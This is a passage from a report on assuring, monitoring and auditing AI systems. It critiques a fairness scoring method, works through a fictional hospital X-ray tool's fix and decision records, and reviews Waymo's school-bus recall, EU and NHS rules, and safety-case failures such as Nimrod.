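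| Average false negative rate | 42.9% | 40.1% | 50.8% |
| ΔFPR | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.304 |
| ΔFNR | 0.694 | 0.424 | 0.701 |
| FDI | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| TSZ | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Published DAS | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| DAS with equal weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| State | Escalated Governance | Restricted | Reassessment Required |

Equal weights reproduce the baseline's score but not the other two. In fact, no set of weights can produce the published scores. To see why, double each figure for balanced sampling and subtract the baseline's:

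| | Baseline | Balanced sampling | Twice balanced minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − FDI | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 1 − ΔFPR | 0.696 | 0.794 | 0.892 |
| 1 − ΔFNR | 0.306 | 0.576 | 0.846 |
| 1 − TSZ | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Published DAS | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Each score is supposed to be a weighted average of the four terms above it, with the same weights for every model. An average can't exceed its largest component, but the score in the last column is 0.94 and its largest component is 0.892. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because the unrounded scores would still give at least 0.925. Either the weights changed between models, which would make the scores incomparable, or the scores contain a mistake.

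The mistake, if it is one, doesn't change which model performs best, because balanced sampling improved every figure in the table. The focal loss result is more worrying. Accuracy fell, the false positive gap didn't change, and the false negative gap widened slightly. The model also missed about half of genuine matches on average, up from 43%. It still moved to a milder state than the baseline because its FDI and TSZ were slightly lower. A lower FDI can mean only that the measures are more consistent about which groups the system is failing.

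Alsayed gives no rule for turning a score into a state, so readers can't tell why a score of 0.48 leads to escalation and 0.52 to reassessment. Alsayed also reports no confidence intervals, and the 0.04 difference could be due to chance.

Alsayed also refers to an evaluation "across healthcare and facial recognition systems", but the experiments used only face data. For healthcare, Alsayed relies on *When AI Gets it Wrong* (Alsayed, 2026), which discusses ten invented medication scenarios. Alsayed chose the AI's answers, including the errors, and did not calculate an FDI. OADA is therefore untested in healthcare, and a hospital should not use its scores to decide whether to keep using a tool.

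### One score or separate limits

Better arithmetic would fix some of these problems, but any weighted score lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. With equal weights in the DAS, a false negative gap of one would lower a system's score by only a quarter of the total. The DAS also leaves out overall error rates. A face-recognition system that never matched anyone would have no gap between groups in either error rate, so it would lose no points on those two terms.

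Separate limits prevent this. Under the hospital's criteria, a low miss rate for other patients can't make up for a high one among women under 40. When the system breaches a limit, staff also know which patients are affected and what kind of precaution to look for.

Under a 10% limit on missed urgent scans, a tool that misses 10.1% fails and one that misses 9.9% passes, although patients would hardly notice the difference. Adding more limits also produces more false alarms, as testing more subgroups does. And limits don't help choose between two versions that both pass.

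Suppose one version of the X-ray tool misses 4% of urgent scans and wrongly flags 18% of non-urgent ones, while another misses 6% and wrongly flags 10%. Out of 4,000 scans, 400 of them urgent, the first version has 8 fewer misses and 288 more false flags. It is better only if a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false flag. To use a weighted score, the hospital has to state how much worse it considers a miss, and radiologists and patients can then dispute that judgment.

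Sometimes options can be compared without weighting the measures. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) applied two single-number measures of fairness to 126 algorithms and found gaps in how well people could interpret them. It proposed a third measure and combined it with Pareto efficiency, which drops any option if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. If the measures are accuracy, average error rates and the gaps between groups, this rule would drop Alsayed's focal-loss model because the baseline is at least as good on all of them. It would then drop the baseline in favour of balanced sampling.

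The balanced-sampling model was the best of the three, but it would still have to meet the limits. It missed 40% of genuine matches on average, with a gap of 42 percentage points between the best and worst groups. An organisation that had set even a generous limit on missed matches would not deploy any of the three models.

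## Judging whether a fix has worked

Soon after the hospital restricted the X-ray tool, the vendor supplied version 1.4, which was meant to fix the missed scans. Over the second quarter, the new version ran in the background, scoring scans from women under 40. It missed 2 of 40 urgent scans, while the old version had missed 6 of 40.

Chance could easily have produced the fall from 15% to 5%. The tool missed 8 of 80 scans in total. If chance alone decided which ones it missed, one quarter or the other would have at least six of the eight misses about 26% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.26). The 95% interval for the new version's miss rate runs from about 1% to 17%. That includes 10%, so Claim 1.2 is still undetermined.

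The fall is also weaker evidence that the fix worked because staff chose to watch this group after seeing its high miss rate. Suppose the first quarter's 400 urgent scans had come from ten groups of 40, and the tool's true miss rate was 6% in every group. In an average quarter, the worst of the ten would have about 5 misses, or 12%, through bad luck. The same group would average 2.4 misses, or 6%, in the next quarter, so a vendor who had changed nothing could claim to have halved its miss rate.

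This is regression to the mean, and it makes any fix that people apply in response to an unusually bad figure look more effective than it is. Partial pooling accounts for this. From the two pooled estimates for women under 40, about 8% and 11%, we would expect 3 or 4 misses in the next 40 scans even if the old version were still running, so 2 misses is barely an improvement.

Waiting for more live data takes a long time. Suppose version 1.4 has a true miss rate of 5%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is under 10%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the hospital needs about 180 urgent scans from this group. At 40 a quarter, that takes over a year. If the true rate were 8%, the hospital would need about 1,300 scans, which would take about eight years.

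### Testing the fix on stored scans

Before testing a fix, staff should write down what they think caused the problem and what the fix should change. Suppose they re-examine the six missed scans and find that five came from the newer scanner, whose images are brighter, although each scanner produced 20 of the 40 scans. Version 1.4 corrects the brightness. If brightness caused the misses, they should fall on the newer scanner and stay about the same on the older one, and false flags should hardly rise.

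The prediction about false flags is a check on whether misses fell only because the vendor lowered the decision threshold. A vendor can always reduce misses that way, but false flags would then go up on both scanners. Comparing one overall score before and after the fix, as Alsayed does, can't distinguish a lower threshold from a fix that worked.

The first test is whether version 1.4 flags the six scans that the old version missed. If it doesn't, the fix has failed. Passing this test proves little, because the vendor may have adjusted the tool until it flagged those six.

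The hospital can learn much more by running both versions on scans it stored before the tool went live, as long as the vendor has never had them. Five quarters of stored scans might give these results:

| | Old version | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 40, newer scanner: urgent scans missed | 20 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Women under 40, older scanner: urgent scans missed | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
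| Women under 40: non-urgent scans flagged | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 216 of 1,800 (12%) |
| Other patients: urgent scans missed | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 92 of 1,800 (5.1%) |
| Other patients: non-urgent scans flagged | 2,916 of 16,200 (18%) | 2,950 of 16,200 (18.2%) |

For women under 40, the miss rate falls from 12% to 5%, and the whole interval for version 1.4 (2.7% to 9.0%) is below the bound. The improvement is on the newer scanner, as predicted. Regression to the mean can't explain it, because nobody chose these scans for their bad results and both versions read the same ones.

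Testing both versions on the same scans also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that, of the 200 urgent scans from women under 40, version 1.4 flagged 16 that the old version missed and missed 2 that the old version flagged. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 18 disagreements would happen less than once in 700 times. A radiologist should still look at the two new misses, in case the brightness correction hides something.

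The rows for other patients matter as much as the first, because a fix that helped young women but raised everyone else's miss rate to 11% would breach Claim 1.1. The hospital should run the same check for every subgroup it has named, including each scanner.

But replaying the stored scans can't show whether version 1.4 fails to load some files from the live system, how radiologists will respond to its flags, or how well it will work on a scanner the hospital buys next year. The results also depend on the old readings being right, although no flags influenced the radiologists who made them.

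### Releasing it in stages

The hospital could run version 1.4 in the background for two weeks, then use its flags on one scanner, then on both. It should keep the old version installed so that it can switch back within minutes.

Each stage should last long enough to reveal the problems it is meant to catch. A week is enough to notice that the tool has stopped scoring files, but far too short to estimate the miss rate for women under 40.

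The hospital must also decide when to end the two-hour rule for women under 40. It could require that the replay supports Claim 1.2, that a quarter's live data does not contradict it (fewer than 8 misses in 40), and that no other named group has moved outside its bound. Staff should agree on these conditions before they see the replay, so that the rule isn't dropped under pressure, as the police's higher face-match threshold was. Without the replay, a result of 2 misses in 40 is not enough to justify ending the rule.

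Replay suits the X-ray tool because a flag doesn't change the image. It is less useful for a driverless car. If the new software stops where the old software drove on, other traffic might have behaved differently, so the rest of the recording no longer applies. Developers can simulate what would have happened, but they rely more on what the cars do after the release.

### Waymo and the school buses

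Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its stop signals on. From September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove past to clear the road.

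Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix, a correction released outside the normal schedule. By then the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta.

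On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District in Texas that software updates were in place. Two weeks later, the district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the school year began, including five times after Waymo's letter. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The district said the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

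Those five violations don't establish that the hotfix failed, because some may have involved cars still running the old software. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November, and the 12 citations it linked to the fault all date from 14 November or earlier. But Waymo had reassured the district before every car had the update, and before anyone could know whether violations would stop.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped running during the hours the school district named, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo kept running, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall changed no software because every car already had the November update.

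### Violations after the recall

To help, the district lent seven buses and a car park in early December for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district's total was 24 violations.

That is five more violations in about eight weeks, compared with an earlier average of 1.5 a week. The eight weeks included holidays. If six of them were school weeks, the district would have expected nine violations at the old rate, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 12% of the time. As with the hospital's 2 in 40, the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the fix helped.

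One of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

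The hotfix could not have prevented this, because it was meant to stop cars from driving on to get out of a bus's way, and this car had stopped and waited for an answer. If Waymo's assurance case claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses, it needs a supporting claim about remote assistants, just as the hospital's case needs Claim 1.3 about radiologists. Waymo could test that claim with recorded clips of stopped buses, much as police could test their operators with matches known to be wrong. Outsiders know very little about this part of the system, and when Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often remote assistants step in, all refused to say.

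### The case for continuing

Waymo refused to suspend service around schools. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. It also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

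If Waymo cars really are much less likely than human drivers to injure pedestrians, taking them off the road for more than eight hours each school day could put children at greater risk. Human drivers in Austin also pass stopped buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News.

The comparison needs a rate, however. Twenty-four violations in about half a school year is roughly 50 a year, or 0.7% of 7,000. Over that period, Waymo's cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses. The safety record for all pedestrians doesn't settle the question either, because it is weak evidence of what happens when a child steps out from behind a bus. The absence of collisions is reassuring, but collisions are so rare that a car could behave dangerously many times before one happened.

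Waymo has accepted restrictions in other cases. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. When cars risked entering closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving. For school buses, it could have looked for a less restrictive measure than the district demanded, such as making cars remain stopped until the stop arms fold in, even if a remote assistant tells them to proceed.

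The district also complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A fleet should in principle do better than people here because one good update corrects every car, although a bad update, such as the August release, also affects them all.

### What the federal agencies have found

The NTSB has added a 25 March violation to its investigation, Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

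On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update.

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update, but the period after the update was also much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most would have come afterwards, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. The actual rate could have risen or fallen, and NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

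NHTSA did ask for the right evidence in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which required Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and exactly which software version was running in each incident. Investigators can use both to calculate a violation rate for each version. NHTSA also asked what part remote assistance had played, which would let investigators separate incidents like the one on 12 January from those the hotfix was supposed to prevent.

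Bot Mutiny notes that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. In Austin, that is some evidence that the fix worked, because all 519 of the school district's buses have cameras. If the cars there had met stopped buses 3,000 times since March without a violation, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 1 in 1,000. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman suspects that many more violations happen where buses have no cameras.

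The fix may therefore have corrected the fault it targeted, but the broader claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses was still false after the update. Waymo should have had to show why that was acceptable or restrict the service while it investigated.

### Approving changes in advance

Waymo's problem began with an update, and the hospital's fix is also an update. Requiring a full new review for every change would delay useful fixes, but never requiring one could let an update invalidate the assurance case without anyone checking.

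The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker of medical AI submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes later without applying again for each one. In Ardic and Dinc's summary, a plan needs clear limits on what may change, tests for each type of change, and a link to monitoring so that poor results in use trigger further action.

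The hospital could put similar terms in its contract with the vendor. The vendor might be free to correct images from new scanners, as long as each version passes a replay in every named subgroup. It would need the hospital's agreement to change the decision threshold or add a new disease. Ardic and Dinc consider this approach compatible with limited initial releases and local checks.

The plan's value depends on which tests it includes. Waymo's August release changed how cars predict other road users' behaviour, but the harm came from how those predictions affected an older feature. Tests of prediction accuracy alone could have missed it. A test that replayed or simulated encounters with school buses would have been much more likely to find it.

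### Re-assessing part of the case

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to avoid rebuilding the whole assurance case after each change. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep most of a trained model fixed and retrain only some of its layers.

Engineers first build the assurance case with AMLAS, the York method, and monitor whether its assumptions still hold. When a monitor raises an alarm, or developers want to change the model, people assess which parts of the case the change affects and record their reasoning. They may decide to restrict the system instead of retraining it. If they retrain, they repeat only the affected AMLAS activities, then update the case and its monitors.

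For version 1.4, the hospital could keep its list of harms, its acceptance criteria and the reading log that supports Claim 1.3. It would need new counts for Claims 1.1 and 1.2 and for false flags, and it would have to change the version number in the context.

It is hard to decide what a change affects. Picardi and colleagues say that even small changes in the training data can have unpredictable effects on a model. They do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assessing a model that learns incrementally, or guidance on whether to gather data, relabel it or restrict the system. An assessor might wrongly skip a part that hasn't changed, such as Waymo's older feature for priority vehicles.

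A sensible compromise is to reuse the assurance case's reasoning but repeat its measurements. Rewriting a hazard analysis takes people weeks, whereas testing a new version on 20,000 stored scans takes mostly computer time. Keeping some layers of the model fixed doesn't justify skipping those tests, because the retrained layers may use the same information differently.

### Decline through approved updates

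A series of updates can make a tool worse even if each one passes its test. If the hospital accepts any version whose miss rate is at most one percentage point above its predecessor's, five updates that each use the full allowance would raise the miss rate from 6% to 11%, above the bound in Claim 1.1. Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials "biocreep". Each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one, so the drugs can get worse over several generations.

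A rule that rejects only "significantly worse" versions gives little protection. If the hospital tested each version on a separate set of 400 urgent scans, a one-sided test at the 5% level would fail to detect a rise from 6% to 8% about 70% of the time. Denney and Pai's airport drifted similarly, through relaxations that each looked harmless.

The remedy is to compare every new version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. The hospital's 10% bound is such a standard, but alone it would let a tool worsen from 6% to nearly 10%. The hospital could also require each version to be within one percentage point of the best version it has approved, and judge this by the whole interval rather than the observed rate. Running the old and new versions on the same scans makes this easier to show, because only the scans on which they disagree affect the difference.

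The stored scans also become less reliable as a test with repeated use. If the vendor tries ten versions and submits the one with the best replay result, that result will probably be better than the version's true performance, for the same reason that the worst subgroup's figure is probably worse than its true performance. After several rounds, the vendor may have fitted the tool to those scans. The hospital should withhold the scans and detailed results from the vendor, limit how many versions it will test, and add each new quarter's scans to the set.

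## Recording the judgement and having it reviewed

To compare a new version of the X-ray tool with the best one it has approved, the hospital needs to know which versions it approved and why. People forget these details quickly. For *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at a public agency that was testing an AI tool for allocating housing support. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one of its users struggled to answer questions about the early stages because they were long ago.

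A decision record is a dated entry stating what an organisation decided about a deployment, who made the decision, what evidence they relied on and how long the decision holds. An outsider who has only the record and the files it cites should be able to reach the same verdict, or say exactly where they disagree.

### A completed record

The hospital's record for the first quarter might look like this:

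| Entry | Decision of 7 April |
|---|---|
| System | X-ray tool, version 1.3, decision threshold 50 |
| Operating conditions | Chest X-rays of patients over 16, taken on the two scanners in the main building; a radiologist reads every scan within the day |
| Claims affected | 1.1 (at most 10% of urgent scans missed overall) and 1.2 (the same in each named subgroup) |
| Evidence | January to March: 24 of 400 urgent scans missed (6%, 95% interval 4.1–8.8%). Women under 40: 6 of 40 missed (15%, interval 7–29%). An annex gives the other subgroups' counts and verdicts. |
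| Limits of the evidence | Nobody has reread a sample of unflagged scans, so the counts leave out any miss that the radiologist also overlooked. Staff don't yet know what caused the six misses. |
| Verdict | Claim 1.1: supported for now, but five more misses would make it undetermined. Claim 1.2: undetermined for women under 40. |
| Action | Restrict. Radiologists read every chest X-ray from a woman under 40 within two hours. The tool scores these scans in the background. |
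| Alternatives rejected | Continue unchanged: the miss rate for these women may be well above 10%. Pause: the referring doctors' marks would probably miss more urgent scans, about 32 a quarter. |
| Dissent | One radiologist preferred a threshold of 40 for women under 40, which would add 21 scans to the urgent queue instead of 330. Not adopted, because the figures come from the same 40 urgent scans and separate thresholds need legal advice. |
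| Owner | Head of radiology |
| Expires | 14 July. If nobody has made a new decision by then, the restriction stays and the AI committee must decide within two weeks. |
| Reopens sooner if | The tool runs an unapproved version; a scanner or its software changes; any scan is still unread after 24 hours; more than 5% of these women's scans in a week wait over two hours; a second reader finds an urgent scan that the tool and the first radiologist both missed |
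| Restriction ends when | The data support Claim 1.2 and the AI committee agrees |

The limits and the dissent belong in the record, even though they make the decision look weaker, because they help the next reviewer decide what to check. The radiologist who disagreed was worried about the length of the urgent queue, so in July staff should check whether other patients waited longer.

Without an expiry date, a temporary decision can last for years, as the police's lower face-match threshold has. The hospital also has to choose what happens if the date passes before anyone has acted. If pausing the system would do little harm, it should stop. Here a pause would probably lead to more missed scans, so the restriction continues and the decision moves to people who can't ignore it.

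### Keeping the documents in step

The decision record links the monitoring log to the assurance case at a particular date. The log holds the measurements, such as each scan's score, flag and final reading, and the case holds the current claims and the argument for them. The decision record should therefore cite the edition of the case that staff used and the part of the log that they counted.

After 7 April, somebody has to update the case to reflect the decision, marking Claim 1.2 as undetermined and adding the claim that radiologists read these women's scans within two hours. This produces a second edition of the case, and the hospital also keeps the first.

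Staff should never edit an old record, even to correct it. Suppose second readings in May find five more missed scans, which makes the count 29 of 405 and leaves Claim 1.1 undetermined. The hospital should write a new record and leave April's unchanged. If someone corrected April's record, nobody could tell later whether the head of radiology had ignored the five misses or hadn't known about them.

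The log is harder to preserve because it keeps changing, for example when a radiologist revises a reading. The hospital can save a copy of the data behind each decision, along with a hash, which is a short code computed from the copy. If anyone alters the copy, its hash will no longer match the saved one.

Some of this material is confidential. The ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases* suggests keeping commercially sensitive or private evidence in a repository that only assessors and auditors can open, and giving patients a summary. The hospital could publish the verdict, the counts and the restriction without releasing any scans or the vendor's code.

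### A standard and an open-source tool

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the international standard for the contents of an assurance case, and its current edition dates from 2022. It requires a main claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but leaves the notation to the organisation. Requiring the same parts makes cases from different vendors easier to compare. The standard covers whether these parts exist and how they fit together, but not their quality, so the hospital's case could conform even if the tool missed half of all urgent scans. A hospital that asks a vendor to follow the standard should name the edition, because older guidance, including the ICO's, still lists the one from 2011.

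Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a framework with a free, open-source tool for building assurance cases. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, hosts the code. Kaas and colleagues demonstrated TEA on a system that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They wanted a case to cover every stage of a project and to include how a system affects the clinicians who use it. They also hope organisations will share and reuse one another's arguments.

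A shared argument could save the hospital some work, and another radiology department's case might list a harm the hospital had overlooked. But copying an argument also makes it easy to produce a convincing document about a system nobody has examined, and the evidence always has to come from the hospital itself.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not ask for an assurance case, but its rules for high-risk systems require much of the same material. The main duties are:

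- Article 11: the provider writes technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keeps it up to date. It must include accuracy for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Under Article 18, the provider keeps it for ten years.
- Article 72: the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan.
- Article 20: a provider with reason to think that the system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
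- Article 26(5): a deployer, such as a hospital, monitors the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation signed on 8 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July and that stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027. AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

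The duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents may already apply to providers of AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists them as applying since 2 August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the later date for the other requirements. A vendor should take legal advice before assuming that it has until 2028.

The fictional hospital is in Britain, so the Act does not apply to it. The Act may still apply to its vendor, because it covers any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the provider is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the vendor is small, its documentation may be less detailed than the hospital would like, because the amendment simplifies documentation duties for small and some medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's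 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The hospital can ask for subgroup results in its contract.

Two of the Act's provisions do not fit the hospital's decision well. Article 26(5) mentions only suspension, so it is unclear whether a hospital in the EU could satisfy it by restricting use for one group. Yet pausing the X-ray tool would probably have harmed more patients than restricting it. The Act also lets deployers delete a system's automatic logs after six months. The hospital may need a year to collect 160 urgent scans from women under 40, so it should keep its logs for much longer than six months.

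### Safety cases in England's health service

England's health service has required something closer to an assurance case since 2009. The DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risks, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

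The manufacturer sets out its argument in a clinical safety case report, which it must share with the hospital. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the report also lists any risk controls that the manufacturer has transferred to the hospital, which must then carry them out and assess the risks in its own setting. For the X-ray tool, the manufacturer's argument might depend on a radiologist reading every scan. The manufacturer can't ensure this, so the hospital needs Claim 1.3 and the reading log to show that every scan is read.

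A hazard log accompanies the report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets requirements for suppliers, calls for the log to track each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. The log would be a natural place for the hospital to cite its decision records.

The current standards date from 2018, and health bodies must "have regard to" them, which normally lets them depart from a standard for a good reason. The underlying law has allowed mandatory information standards for organisations since July 2025 and for IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England says future revisions are likely to use these powers.

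NHS England also held 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They called AI governance a critical gap and said monitoring after release needed strengthening and current compliance checks were insufficient. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. For now, a hospital could follow both standards and still have no rule for when a bad monitoring figure should restrict an AI tool.

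### How people review a case

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All of them relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, but only five described checking whether the supporting claims justified the conclusion at each step of the argument, which they contrasted with reviews that mostly corrected spelling, grammar or notation. Only six said they had used an assessment of confidence in a case to support a decision to deploy a system.

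Reviewing a large case is also slow. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that cases can run to hundreds of pages and that reviewers may have to dig out the argument themselves, a task safety engineers call "industrial archaeology". Case writers make this worse when they assume the reviewer knows the system as well as they do. The paper explores using language models as reviewers. A model could plausibly find claims that lack evidence, but it couldn't tell from the document whether the radiologists had really read the scans.

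Auditors can make the same mistake. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom checked what was happening in practice. At the hospital, a reviewer should pick 20 unflagged scans at random and find out who read them and when, because confirming that a reading log exists would prove very little.

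### Bringing in a third party

Kim and colleagues propose a standard procedure for outside reviewers. A matrix assigns responsibilities at each stage of a system's life to people ranging from leaders and developers to users and those affected. The reviewers interview these people using a prepared list of questions, and collect documents, data and code. They then rate the organisation's practices and results on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and write a report with recommendations.

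The report gives the whole system one of four grades, and the lowest is for inadequate access. This is useful because an organisation can't get a vague but favourable report by withholding its data.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private company about its tool for labelling business documents, and seven people about the housing tool. The reviews found problems with both tools. A leader at the company said it had built the document tool partly to show that it was "doing something in the AI domain", and a designer said nobody had asked for it. The company had already abandoned the tool. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people in need but had no way to find out.

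Six outside experts also gave their opinions after hearing a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the procedure was sound and usable, but one said they couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked for submitting to third-party assurance.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is early. Members of the research team carried out both reviews. They had used the first set of interviews to help design the rating scale, which they then applied to the same system. They did not collect performance data on either system. A full review with so little access would arguably get the lowest grade on their own grading scale. The research also received funding through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could benefit if third-party assurance became common.

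The procedure mainly assesses how well an organisation develops and runs AI, not whether a particular claim is true. The hospital might get a high grade for its practices while the tool still missed 15% of urgent scans from women under 40. An outside reviewer should therefore also recount a sample of the evidence under each claim. A hospital that can't afford a specialist firm could exchange reviewers with another hospital.

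### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft had been declared safe in a safety case completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, described the problems with the safety case in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The military had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturers. None of the people who operated the aircraft helped to write it, and few knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with.

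The Haddon-Cave inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod called the aircraft's safety case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the aircraft was ageing and had a history of fuel leaks.

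Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, and Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". The inquiry recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, bringing them in-house and having the people who run the equipment help to write them. In-house writing is compatible with third-party review, as long as the outsiders check the case and leave the writing to people who know the system.

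At the hospital, the radiologists who use the X-ray tool should help write its assurance case. A decision record would also help with open risks, because a named person would have to accept each one until a stated date. That person might still not take the risk seriously, and an official who signs off a safety case during a slide show could sign a decision record the same way.

### Confirmation bias

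Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made a more general criticism. Her mailing-list post *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014) summarises her objections, the first of which is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. She thinks most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, also says that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". The higher accident rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway and Britain introduced safety cases there after the disastrous Piper Alpha fire of 1988. A fair test would compare similar installations with and without safety cases.

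The criticism about bias is much stronger. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

The hospital's staff guarded against some of this by setting their 10% bound before seeing any results. But somebody still chooses which harms to list, which groups to name and whether to pay for second readings.

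Another protection is to look systematically for doubts about the case, called defeaters, and record them in it, as Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes. The paper describes good external reviewers as a defence against bias but notes that they usually arrive late and only occasionally. It also describes a "countercase", an argument that the main claim is false. At the hospital, a radiologist who had no part in buying the tool could spend a day writing the best argument for withdrawing it. The head of radiology would then have to answer it in writing.

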